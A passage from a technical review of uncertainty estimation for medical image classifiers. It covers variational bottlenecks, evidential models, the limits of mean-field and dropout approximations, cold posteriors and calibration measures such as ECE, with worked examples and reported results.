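Here r(z) is a fixed bell curve, and β sets the penalty for passing information from the image into the code. To classify a new image, the computer runs the encoder once, draws several codes and averages the classifier's probabilities. A dozen draws were enough in tests on handwritten digits. Extra draws add little computation because most of the work is in the encoder, which runs only once.

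With β at 0.001, the model misread 1.13% of the digits, against 1.38% for an ordinary network. Above a β of about 0.01, the code carried less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart, and errors rose sharply. When β was very small, the deviations shrank almost to zero, so the draws were nearly identical. A developer who picks β for accuracy therefore also decides, perhaps unintentionally, how much uncertainty the model can report. *Flexible Variational Information Bottleneck* (Kudo, Ono and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to get the best model for every reasonable β from a single training run. A developer can then choose the β with the best calibration, and the paper reports better calibration than other bottleneck and calibration methods.

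The entropy formulas from the previous section also work on these draws, but the results mean something different. Suppose a film's code lies on the border between two diagnoses, so that half the draws give a 0.95 probability of disease and half give 0.05. The mutual information is 0.71 bits, the same as for the film on which the sampled networks disagreed, but here one network produced every draw. More training films might move the border, but they wouldn't necessarily make this film's code any clearer, so calling the 0.71 bits epistemic would be misleading.

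Researchers disagree about whether the spread over codes is epistemic or aleatoric. Dawood, Chen and colleagues (2023) call it epistemic in *Uncertainty aware training to improve deep learning model calibration*. *An Uncertainty Estimation Framework for Risk Assessment* (2020), which classifies heart rhythms, calls it aleatoric, as do Adams and Elhabian (2022) in *From Images to Probabilistic Anatomical Shapes*, which uses a bottleneck to predict the shape of organs and bones from 3D scans. Aleatoric better fits the definitions used here. Retraining a model on several times as many patients would test this directly by showing whether the spread for the same images shrinks.

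Van Sonsbeek, Zhen and colleagues (2021) developed a version for chest radiographs in *Variational Knowledge Distillation for Disease Classification in Chest X-Rays*. One network turns the radiograph into a distribution over codes of 512 numbers, and another does the same with the text of the patient's record. Training pulls the two distributions together, so the radiograph's code comes to include information the text would have provided. In use, the model needs only the radiograph, and it classifies codes drawn from the radiograph's distribution.

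The researchers trained the model on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 films with their reports. They measured the AUC, which is the chance that a film with a finding scores higher than a film without it. The average AUC across labels was 0.839, compared with 0.807 for the same classifier without the text. On a second collection of 7,470 films, adding the text raised the average from 0.837 to 0.885, but the AUC for pneumothorax fell from 0.784 to 0.637. A rule-based program had extracted the labels from the same text, so part of the gain may come from learning how the reports describe a film. The results give good reason to think that classifying from random codes need not reduce accuracy, but the researchers reported only AUC and did not test whether a wide spread of answers indicates an error.

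Dawood and colleagues used the spread of the latent codes to estimate uncertainty in two tasks based on heart MRI scans. One was diagnosing coronary artery disease, and the other was predicting which patients would respond to cardiac resynchronisation therapy, a treatment that uses a pacemaker to coordinate the heartbeat. One network outlines the heart in each frame of the scan, a variational autoencoder compresses the outlines into codes, and a classifier labels the codes positive or negative. For each patient, the model draws 20 codes and records the share C that the classifier labels positive.

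Their most successful method uses C to weight the training examples. A truly positive patient gets the weight 1 − C, and a truly negative one gets C. If 19 of the 20 draws are positive for a patient who did respond, the weight is 0.05. If only 5 are positive, it is 0.75, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training. Compared with the same model without this weighting, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell by 17% for the treatment task and 22% for the diagnosis task. Accuracy rose slightly, from 69% to 70% for treatment and from 70% to 72% for diagnosis. Other measures of calibration favoured other training methods.

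*Latent Space Analysis for Interpretable Uncertainty in Melanoma Classification* (2025) trains a variational autoencoder on photographs of skin lesions so that similar-looking lesions get similar latent codes. When the classifier's prediction is uncertain, the system retrieves earlier lesions with nearby codes so the doctor can compare them with the new one.

### Several plausible readings of one image

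Averaging the draws gives a single probability, which is enough for one yes-or-no finding but not for an answer with many parts that depend on one another. Suppose two radiologists outline a faint shadow on a CT scan as a tumour, and two others mark nothing. An ordinary network that labels each pixel separately will at best give every pixel in the shadow a probability of 0.5. Drawing each pixel independently from those probabilities produces speckle, which matches none of the four readings.

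The Probabilistic U-Net, which Kohl and colleagues published in 2018, generates whole outlines of structures in medical images. It combines a U-Net, a standard network for this task, with a variational autoencoder. In training, one encoder produces a distribution over codes from the image and one expert's outline, and a second encoder produces a distribution from the image alone. The U-Net combines a code from the first encoder with its own analysis of the image to reproduce that expert's outline, and a penalty pulls the second encoder's distribution towards the first's. After training, the model draws codes from the second encoder's distribution. Each code yields one complete outline, and only the last few layers run again for each new draw.

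Disagreement among experts about the same image is aleatoric uncertainty, although some of it comes from the habits of the readers and not from the image. Kohl and colleagues tested their model on lung CT scans that four radiologists had marked independently. To score such a model, one must compare its set of outlines with the experts' set, and the usual measure is the generalized energy distance:

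$$D^2 = 2\,d_{\text{model, expert}} - d_{\text{model, model}} - d_{\text{expert, expert}}$$

Each d is the average distance between two outlines sampled from the sources in its subscript, with distance defined as one minus the overlap. In the example of the four radiologists, a model that always draws the tumour has an average distance of 0.5 from the experts. Its outlines never differ from each other, and two experts picked at random with replacement differ by 0.5 on average, so its score is 2 × 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. A model that draws the tumour half the time scores 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, a perfect match.

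Later researchers extended the approach. *Bayesian approaches for Quantifying Clinicians' Variability in Medical Image Quantification* (Jeon, Jang and colleagues, 2022) reports that Baumgartner and colleagues built a model in 2019 whose range of outlines closely resembles that of several experts. That year, Hu and colleagues combined the Probabilistic U-Net with dropout and used the variance between clinicians' outlines to define aleatoric uncertainty.

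Methods with random weights can also imitate disagreement between experts. Jeon and colleagues compared three of them on MRI scans of the prostate and the developing brain, which six or seven experts had outlined. A deep ensemble had the lowest average distance from the experts, 0.147, while Monte Carlo dropout and a U-Net with a variational last layer both scored 0.194. Training one ensemble on outlines picked at random from all the experts worked better than training separate models for each expert, which gave 0.169. But the ranking is tentative, because the validation sets held only seven prostate scans and five brain scans, and scores varied more between scans than between methods. The ensemble here uses differences between networks, normally a sign of epistemic uncertainty, to represent the experts' disagreement about the image.

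The same reasoning applies to classification when an image can have several findings at once. One radiologist may read a shadow as consolidation with pneumonia, and another as atelectasis, a collapsed part of the lung. Each sample of the latent code gives a complete reading, so a set of samples can show that consolidation and pneumonia go together and exclude atelectasis, which three separate probabilities of 0.5 would not show.

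### Poor reconstructions and low likelihoods

A variational autoencoder can also flag images unlike those it trained on, which captures a form of epistemic uncertainty. The encoder and decoder learn to compress and rebuild the usual images. If an image shows a goitre and no training image did, the reconstruction may lack it. The difference between the original and the reconstruction then serves as a warning. The ELBO can also be used to estimate the image's likelihood, the probability the model assigns to it, and a low value is a reason to distrust the classifier. A later section covers a user study of uncertainty based on reconstructions.

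Likelihood can fail badly at identifying images unlike the training data. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues trained several kinds of generative model, including variational autoencoders, on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models then gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles.

A generative model can assign a higher likelihood to an unrealistic image than to a real one. Suppose a crude model treats every pixel of a radiograph as an independent draw from the same normal distribution. In a uniform grey square at the mean intensity, every pixel sits at the peak of that distribution. The pixels of a real film are spread around the peak, which lowers the log likelihood by half a unit per pixel on average, or about 25,000 units for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The grey square is therefore far more likely under this model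 than any real film. Actual generative models are much better, but smooth images with little detail still tend to receive high likelihoods, and a badly blurred radiograph could too. Reconstruction has a similar weakness, because a decoder can often reproduce a simple image accurately even if it has never seen anything like it.

The spread of the code is no more dependable as a warning. *Remedying uncertainty representations in visual inference through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders* (2024) averages all the images in a dataset, pixel by pixel, into one blurry picture that contains no useful information. For handwritten digits, a standard variational autoencoder gave this picture a code with an average deviation of 0.17, which is typical of real digits. A code that reflected the lack of information would have the prior's deviation of 1.

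The paper's remedy is an additional hidden variable that scales the whole image. This raised the average deviation for the blurry digit to 0.36, higher than for nearly all real digits. The improvement was smaller on chest radiographs because an average radiograph still looks much like a real one. This may be a general difficulty with medical images, because technicians take them in standard positions.

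Another remedy measures how unfamiliar an image is from its code instead of its pixels. In *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018) use each image's penalty, which they call its rate. An unusual image tends to need a code far from those of the training images, so its rate is high. They trained a bottleneck classifier on photographs of clothing, then tested it with other kinds of images mixed in. The classifier's entropy was better than the rate at finding its mistakes, with an AUC of 0.91 against 0.85, but an ordinary network's entropy did just as well. The rate was better at separating handwritten digits from clothing, with an AUC of 0.93 against 0.73 for the ordinary network's entropy, which rose to 0.89 after temperature scaling.

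The two measures can also differ in useful ways. The classifier labeled one photograph a handbag with certainty, but the bag's unusually long handle gave the image a high rate. A medical equivalent would be a confident diagnosis on a film that is unlike the others. But the rate was much weaker at detecting clothing flipped left to right, with an AUC of only 0.69, and temperature scaling did better than the rate on random noise and upside-down images.

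*Variational Encoder-based Reliable Classification* (2020) combines reconstruction with a check on neighbouring cases. The system finds the training images whose codes are closest to the new image's code and collects their labels. If all the labels match the classifier's answer, the system reports that it knows. If only some match, it reports that it may know, and if none match, that it does not know. When the reconstruction is poor, the system adds an arbitrary extra label to the collection, so it cannot report that it knows.

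Uncertainty estimates can fail to flag unfamiliar medical images. In *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on small microscope images of eight types of blood cell. They then mixed in slides of bowel tissue, images of kidney cells and CT scans of abdominal organs, and used the AUC to measure how often a classifier rated an unfamiliar image more uncertain than a blood cell. An ordinary softmax network had an AUC of 0.44, so it was usually more confident about the unfamiliar images. A deep ensemble of five networks reached 0.52, barely better than guessing. NatPN, which estimates how common an image's internal features were in training, reached 0.65, but at a threshold that accepted 95% of the blood cells, it still accepted 90% of the unfamiliar images.

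### Class probabilities as the hidden variable

Evidential models put the uncertainty directly on the class probabilities, so they need no repeated draws. For each image, the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for every class. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. If eₖ is the evidence for class k and there are K classes, then

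$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

where p̂ₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and u measures how little evidence there is in total. Three hypothetical films show the difference between a balanced case and an unfamiliar one.

| Film | Evidence for disease | Evidence against | Probability of disease | Uncertainty u |
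|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 18 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Ambiguous | 49 | 49 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Unfamiliar | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An ambiguous film and an unfamiliar one can have the same predicted probability. For the ambiguous film, the model has plenty of evidence for both diagnoses, which reflects aleatoric uncertainty. For the unfamiliar film, it has no evidence for either, which reflects epistemic uncertainty. Whether the network outputs little evidence for unfamiliar films depends on its training.

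Ghesu, Georgescu and colleagues (2020) applied such a model to chest radiographs in *Quantifying and Leveraging Predictive Uncertainty for Medical Image Assessment*. Their method comes from the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, not from variational inference. They used 112,120 films from one public dataset and 185,421 from a cancer screening trial. Leaving out the most uncertain films, fewer than a quarter of the total, raised the AUC by 8% to 0.91. The remaining films were easier to classify, so the gain does not mean that the classifier itself improved. A panel of radiologists also reviewed some of the labels, and the uncertainty estimates helped distinguish wrong labels from right ones.

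Tang and colleagues identify a flaw in the usual training of evidential models. The standard loss combines the squared error of the predicted probabilities with a penalty on evidence for the wrong classes only. Suppose a film shows disease and the network outputs no evidence against it. Raising the evidence for disease from 9 to 999 slightly reduces the squared error and leaves the penalty at zero. The network can therefore keep lowering its loss by increasing this evidence without limit, and it may then produce large amounts of evidence for random noise too.

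Their solution treats the class probabilities p as a latent variable with a flat prior, under which every set of probabilities is equally plausible. The network's Dirichlet distribution then plays the role of q(p | x), and the ELBO is

$$\log P(y \mid x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(p \mid x)}[\log P(y \mid p)] - \mathrm{KL}[q(p \mid x)\,\|\,P(p)]$$

The penalty now applies to all the evidence, including evidence for the right class. In the example, raising the evidence for disease from 9 to 999 increases the penalty from 1.40 to 5.91 but reduces the squared-error term by only about 0.03. For blood cells, the researchers multiply the penalty by 0.1, a value they chose on held-out images, so the objective is not strictly the ELBO. The weighted penalty still rises by 0.45, far more than the squared-error term falls. The researchers also replace the network's last layer with one that compares the direction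 of an image's features with a typical example of each class, which limits how large the evidence can get.

In the blood cell experiment, the standard evidential model reached an AUC of 0.30 on the unfamiliar images, worse than the plain softmax network. The variational version reached 0.75, the best of the eight methods compared. At the threshold that accepted 95% of the blood cells, the variational version accepted 37% of the unfamiliar images and the standard version accepted 97%, though any doctor would see at once that these images were not blood cells. The variational version classified 89.7% of blood cells correctly, slightly fewer than the deep ensemble (90.2%), but it needed only one run per image. Because it changed both the loss and the last layer, comparing it with the standard version does not show how much of the gain came from the variational objective.

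## What theory says these estimates can miss

Variational inference approximates Bayesian averaging, so its uncertainty estimates can fail in two ways. The assumptions behind the averaging may not fit real patients, and the approximation may be far from the exact average.

### What exact averaging guarantees

If the true rule linking films to diagnoses were one setting of the network's weights, drawn at random from the prior, then averaging over the exact posterior would give the best possible predictions from the training data, on average over such draws. The predictions would also be calibrated, so 80% of the films given a 0.8 probability of pneumothorax would show one. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) tested this ideal case in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, using small networks and artificial data generated from the prior, and the ordinary Bayesian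 posterior did predict best.

Real films do not come from such a process. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, distinguish uncertainty within a model from the mismatch between the model and the world. In their example, a researcher uses only two parameters to describe a process that has four. More data narrow the posterior around the best two-parameter description, but that description is still wrong, and the posterior's width does not show by how much. The skin classifier from the first section has this problem with conditions outside its list, because none of the networks being averaged has the right answer among its outputs.

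The usual Gaussian prior is doubtful too. Wenzel and colleagues drew networks at random from a prior with a standard deviation of 1, and each network put most of the everyday photographs it was shown into just a few classes. The guarantee assumes that the prior is right, but nobody expects photographs, or patients, to fall into classes this way.

### Correlated weights and understated variance

Suppose the exact posterior covers two weights, each with a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. Most of the probability then lies along a narrow diagonal ridge, where the weights rise and fall together. A mean-field fit cannot tilt, because it treats the weights as independent. If it gives each weight a variance s, its divergence from the posterior is

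$$\mathrm{KL}(s) = \frac{s}{0.19} - \ln s + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.19 - 1$$

where 0.19 is 1 − 0.9². The minimum is at s = 0.19, with a divergence of 0.83. Keeping the correct variance of 1 would give a divergence of 3.43, so training shrinks each variance to less than a fifth of its true value. The result, 0.19, is how much one weight could vary if the other were fixed.

Variational inference favors a narrow fit over a wide one because of the direction in which it measures the divergence between its approximation, q, and the posterior. It averages the log ratio of q to the posterior over draws from q. A draw that lands where the posterior has almost no probability therefore adds a large amount, while a plausible setting that q rarely draws adds almost nothing. The same reasoning applies to a variational autoencoder whose encoder treats the numbers in the code as independent.

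The size and direction of the error depend on the prediction. If a film's score depends on the sum of the two weights, the true variance is 3.8 and the mean-field variance is 0.38, a tenth of the true value. If the score depends on their difference, the true variance is 0.2 and the mean-field variance is again 0.38, almost twice the true value. The approximation can therefore change which of two films looks more uncertain, and multiplying all the variances by one correction factor would not restore the order.

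A single bell curve also tends to fit only one peak when the posterior has several. If two very different sets of weights explain the training films equally well, the fit may represent only one of them and so give a confident prediction for a film on which they disagree.

Le Folgoc and colleagues offer software that lets weights vary together along a few shared directions. They tested it on a model with ten weights whose exact posterior is known. The divergence from that posterior was 3.19 for mean-field, 3.80 with two shared directions, 4.25 with four and 0.84 with ten, so modelling some of the correlation did not reliably help. Sampling the posterior avoids restricting how the weights can vary together, and Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, report better calibration from sampling than from a variational fit.

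### Patients between two familiar groups

A small network that predicts lung capacity from age, trained only on patients in their twenties and seventies, should be less certain about a fifty-year-old than about either group. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that two common approximations cannot express this higher uncertainty in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units.

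For mean-field inference, the variance at certain points between two inputs cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the two inputs. This theorem covers the fifty-year-old if the developer has centred the ages so that zero falls midway between the two groups. If the variance is 0.01 for each group, it can be at most 0.02 at fifty. For Monte Carlo dropout that does not drop inputs, the limit is the larger of the two variances, which is 0.01 here. Changing the prior or the training method cannot remove these limits, because they apply to every distribution in the approximating family.

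The proof starts from the variance of the output when the first layer is fixed:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\psi(a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b]$$

Here aᵢ(x) is the signal reaching hidden unit i, ψ replaces negative signals with zero, wᵢ is the unit's outgoing weight, and b is a constant added at the end. Each signal changes linearly with x, so each squared term, and therefore their sum, is flat or curves upwards. This means the variance cannot rise to a hump between two low points. Correlated weights would add cross terms, some negative, which could lower the variance at the two groups without lowering it in between.

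Foong and colleagues trained networks of 50 hidden units on two clusters of points. Two reference methods that closely follow the exact posterior gave much higher uncertainty in the gap between the clusters than at the clusters themselves. Mean-field inference and dropout were as confident in the gap as at the data. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the linearised Laplace approximation, an older technique that fits a bell curve around the trained weights, does far better in such gaps.

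In *Liberty or Depth*, Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) replied that the restriction matters much less in deep networks. Suppose one path through a network multiplies weights a and b, and another a and c. The three weights are independent, but the two products share a, so they tend to rise and fall together. Depth can create the correlations that mean-field inference leaves out. They proved that a mean-field network with two hidden layers can match any well-behaved distribution of predictions as closely as desired, if the second layer is wide enough.

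They also compared methods on a large collection of everyday photographs. One method, SWAG, is not variational. It fits a bell curve to the weights that a network passes through late in training. For a 152-layer network, ignoring correlations between weights gave higher accuracy than including some of them (80.0% against 79.1%) but worse calibration, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.057 instead of 0.028.

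Foong and colleagues agree that deep networks are flexible enough, and they prove a similar result for the mean and variance of predictions. The dispute is about whether training uses that flexibility. In their experiments, deeper mean-field and dropout networks often understated the standard deviation between clusters of data by a factor of ten. When they started a network from weights that already gave the right uncertainty, maximizing the ELBO removed it. By contrast, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that a three-layer mean-field network showed clear uncertainty between clusters, though less than sampling gave.

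The restriction can do practical harm when developers use uncertainty to decide which cases to label next. Foong and colleagues tested this on 11,934 records from a ship's engine. After 50 choices, a mean-field network with one hidden layer had an error of 0.94 when it chose records by uncertainty, against 0.15 when it chose them at random, because it kept choosing extreme records and ignored clusters in the middle. With four hidden layers, choosing by uncertainty did no better than choosing at random (0.31 against 0.32). With the reference method, choosing by uncertainty cut the error from 0.12 to 0.04.

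Foong and colleagues consider the problem most relevant to data with few dimensions, whereas a radiograph has tens of thousands of pixels. But the variance formula also applies to a deep classifier in which only the last layer is variational, the design that Abboud and colleagues recommend when speed matters. The features from the earlier layers take the place of ψ(aᵢ). If the last layer's weights are independent and a radiograph's features lie midway between two familiar groups, the variance of its raw scores cannot exceed that of the more uncertain group. The radiograph may still get a probability near 0.5, so total uncertainty can rise while the epistemic part stays low.

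### Whether Monte Carlo dropout is Bayesian

Gal and Ghahramani argued that dropout training is a form of variational inference, and this is now a standard view. The review *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) calls dropout training "proper variational inference at no extra cost" when training also penalizes large weights.

One objection is that dropout uncertainty can fail to shrink as the training set grows. Foong and colleagues cite an observation by Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), that copying every training example leaves the dropout predictions unchanged. Training minimizes the average loss per example plus a penalty, and copying changes neither, so the weights and the spread stay the same. In a Bayesian calculation, ten copies would count as ten times the evidence and typically narrow the standard deviation by a factor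 of about three. The dropout spread in a linear model does not shrink with new examples either, if the dropout rate and the penalty stay fixed. In the ship experiment, the dropout networks remained uncertain about clusters they had already sampled heavily.

Le Folgoc and colleagues, who work in medical imaging, call Monte Carlo dropout "essentially non-Bayesian". If two weights have learned values of 0.6 and 0.4, dropout allows only four combinations: both weights, the first alone, the second alone, or neither. If the true values are 0.5 and 0.5, dropout gives them zero probability. With ten weights there are 1,024 combinations, and in their test none matched the true model. This alone does not make the predictions bad, because a combination near the truth might still predict well. The more serious problem is that switching weights off determines where the combinations lie, whatever the shape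 of the posterior. Disagreement between runs may therefore reflect the method rather than the evidence.

Dropout can also be read as a different model, in which each weight has an on/off switch and the dropout rate is the prior for the switches. A Bayesian analysis would update the switch probabilities after seeing the data, but dropout keeps drawing the switches from the prior.

Defenders can answer that the objection about data assumes a fixed dropout rate and a fixed penalty. Under Gal's derivation, a developer who keeps the same prior must weaken the penalty as the training set grows. *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (2021) notes that developers mostly set the rate arbitrarily, often at 0.5, or try several values. A learned rate, as in Concrete Dropout, can fall as data accumulate, which would narrow the spread. These adjustments answer much of the objection about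 data, but not the one about the fixed pattern of combinations.

If a hospital doubles its training set and its dropout uncertainty stays the same, the network may still have learned from the new images. The hospital would need to know whether the developers had adjusted the dropout rate and the weight penalty before it could interpret the result.

### Cold posteriors

These criticisms assume that the exact posterior is the right target. Wenzel and colleagues questioned this by raising the posterior to a power:

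$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

T is the temperature. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and lower values sharpen it, as if the training set contained each image 1/T times. In the earlier example of a network with a single weight, the two possible values had posterior probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. At T = 0.5, these become 0.1 and 0.9.

Wenzel et al. (2020) drew samples from the posteriors of two networks, one for small everyday photographs and one for film reviews. At temperature T = 1, which corresponds to the true Bayes posterior, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network with ordinary training. Lowering the temperature improved them, and for the photographs they beat the single network at temperatures below about 0.1. This improvement is called the cold posterior effect. Researchers using variational inference had already been doing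 something similar by shrinking the penalty for distance from the prior, in one case to between a thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of its proper size.

Wenzel and colleagues tested several explanations for the effect. Their sampling passed checks for accuracy, and changing the batch size made little difference. They suspected the prior, partly because the effect was stronger in larger networks, but none of the widths they tried for the prior's bell curve removed the effect.

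Another proposed explanation for the cold posterior effect is data curation. Benchmark collections often keep only images on which labellers agree, so each label carries more information than the model assumes, and a sharper posterior makes up for this. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), curation explains only part of the effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports that curation, the prior or data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images, such as flipped or shifted ones) can each produce it alone. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) offers a unifying explanation, arguing that the effect appears only when the Bayesian model underfits, meaning that it follows the training data too loosely.

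Developers of medical networks often use augmentation and labels agreed by several experts, so their networks may well predict better when cooled. Cooling also reduces the disagreement between sampled networks, so a mutual information of 0.1 bits does not mean the same thing in a cooled model as in an uncooled one. A threshold for asking a second reader that was set on one model must be checked again before it is used on the other.

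### Near-exact sampling

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which explores the posterior by simulating a particle that slides over its surface. For one set of small photographs, this took as much computation as 60 million passes through the training data. The method is useless clinically, but it shows the posterior that faster methods are meant to approximate.

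Without data augmentation, the posterior at T = 1 predicted better than both ordinary training and deep ensembles. Izmailov and colleagues also reran Wenzel and colleagues' code and found that the cold posterior effect vanished when they turned augmentation off. They conclude that the effect is largely an artefact of augmentation, but the experiments that produced it from curation or the prior alone suggest that augmentation is not the whole explanation.

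The table compares 20-layer networks on ordinary photographs and on copies with noise, blur and other corruptions. Agreement is the share of ordinary photographs for which a method and the sampled posterior predicted the same class. The sampled posterior's own agreement figure compares one run of the sampler with the others.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement with sampled posterior |
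|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled posterior | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |

The deep ensemble matched the sampled posterior better than mean-field inference did, although only mean-field inference is designed to approximate it. Mean-field predictions were also more confident than the sampled ones, as the example with two weights would suggest. Even so, mean-field inference and deep ensembles were the best calibrated methods on the ordinary photographs, where the sampled posterior was somewhat underconfident. A method that matches the exact posterior more closely is therefore not necessarily better calibrated, so a developer has to measure calibration directly.

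The corrupted photographs matter more for hospitals, whose scanners and patients differ from those in the training data. On them, the sampled posterior did worse than the deep ensemble and mean-field inference, and no better than one ordinary network. Xu and colleagues attribute the overconfidence of variational networks on unfamiliar images to the approximation, not to Bayesian inference itself, but these results make it less likely that a better approximation would be enough to fix the problem. Sampling was slightly better than deep ensembles at recognizing unfamiliar images. It separated photographs of house numbers from the training classes with an AUC of 0.88, against 0.85 for the ensembles, but a method designed for the task reached 0.99.

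### Conflict and ignorance

Even a perfect posterior still has to be turned into an uncertainty score. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept that the entropy split is mathematically correct but argue that expected entropy and mutual information are poor measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, respectively. The table shows, in bits, three states a model could be in about one film.

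| Probability of disease, according to the model | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The middle row is the usual way to represent complete ignorance, and it matches the unfamiliar film for which an evidential model had no evidence either way. Yet the method labels most of the uncertainty in that row aleatoric. Mutual information is highest in the last row, where the model has ruled out everything except two certain answers. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

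The figures in the middle row are still correct as averages. If all probabilities are equally likely, learning the true one would leave 0.72 bits of uncertainty on average. But that 0.72 comes from the model's starting assumption, not from the image. A clinician who took it as a sign of an ambiguous image might order another view when the problem is that the network has seen too few similar patients.

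Wimmer and colleagues looked for such errors in experiments with deep ensembles and a Laplace approximation, using ten networks for each. They trained on 1% to 100% of two datasets of small images. The noise in the images stayed the same, so the aleatoric estimate should not have started high and fallen as the training data increased, but it did in three of four cases. When they shrank the images to 3 by 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed, and the ensembles' epistemic uncertainty stayed very low.

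The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depended on the method. In one experiment, networks learned to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and were then tested on irregular polygons. Uncertainty rose with both methods, as it should. With the Laplace approximation, nearly all of the increase was epistemic, while with the ensemble it was divided between the two types. A system that sends "epistemic" cases to a specialist and "aleatoric" ones for another scan could therefore treat the same patient differently depending on which method its developers chose.

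Total uncertainty behaved fairly sensibly in these tests, so it is safer for deciding whether a film needs a second look. The split is better used as a hint about why the model is uncertain, especially for models trained on few patients. Even a correct split would not show whether more films from the usual patients would help, as *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves for an extreme case.

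## How calibration and error detection are measured

Theory cannot settle whether a particular model's uncertainty estimates are good, so developers have to run the model on labelled images it has not seen before and compare its uncertainty with its mistakes. They can test calibration or error detection. Each has several measures, and the choice of measure can change which model looks better.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

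A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The developer sorts the test images into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1, and plots the share of each bin's images that the model classified correctly against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence, and an overconfident model's points fall below it.

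The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here n is the number of images, M is the number of bins, |Bₘ| is the number of images in bin m, and acc and conf are that bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a classifier's predictions for 200 images fall into three bins. The first bin has 100 images with an average confidence of 0.9, and the classifier gets 80 right, a gap of 0.1 between confidence and accuracy. The second has 60 images with an average confidence of 0.7, and it gets 45 right, a gap of 0.05. The third has 40 images with an average confidence of 0.55, and it gets 22 right, so the gap is 0. The ECE is (100 × 0.1 + 60 × 0.05 + 40 × 0) / 200 = 0.065.

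The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how confidence is divided into bins. Poduval, Loya and Sethi (2020), in *Functional Space Variational Inference for Uncertainty Estimation in Computer Aided Diagnosis*, used 15 bins, a common choice, to compare four skin lesion classifiers. Wide bins can hide calibration errors that cancel out. Suppose a classifier makes 50 predictions with a confidence of 0.82, of which 47 are right, and another 50 with a confidence of 0.98, of which 43 are right. A single bin from 0.8 to 1 has an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.90, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.9 raises the ECE to 0.12.

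Narrower bins hold fewer images, so chance alone produces larger gaps between confidence and accuracy. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated at 0.8, a bin of 10 images will still show a gap of about 0.10 on average, and a bin of 1,000 images a gap of about 0.01. Part of the ECE on a small medical test set may therefore be bias caused by chance. *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (Laves, Ihler and colleagues, 2020) includes its anonymous reviews, and one reviewer objects that the size of this bias differs between models, so comparing two models by ECE can mislead.

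The ECE can also hide overconfidence on rare diseases. Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 films and reports pneumothorax on ten of them with a confidence of 0.9, but only three of the ten patients have it. Even in a bin of their own, those films would add only 0.006 to the ECE, despite a gap of 0.6 between confidence and accuracy. In practice they share the bin with many correct "absent" answers, which hide the gap almost completely. The classwise ECE calculates a separate error for each class and averages them, so overconfidence in one class cannot cancel underconfidence in another. But it spreads the same test images over many more bins, which makes the estimate noisier.

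### Brier score and negative log-likelihood

Scoring rules avoid bins by grading each prediction separately. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct diagnosis:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2, \qquad \mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{i}(\text{correct class})$$

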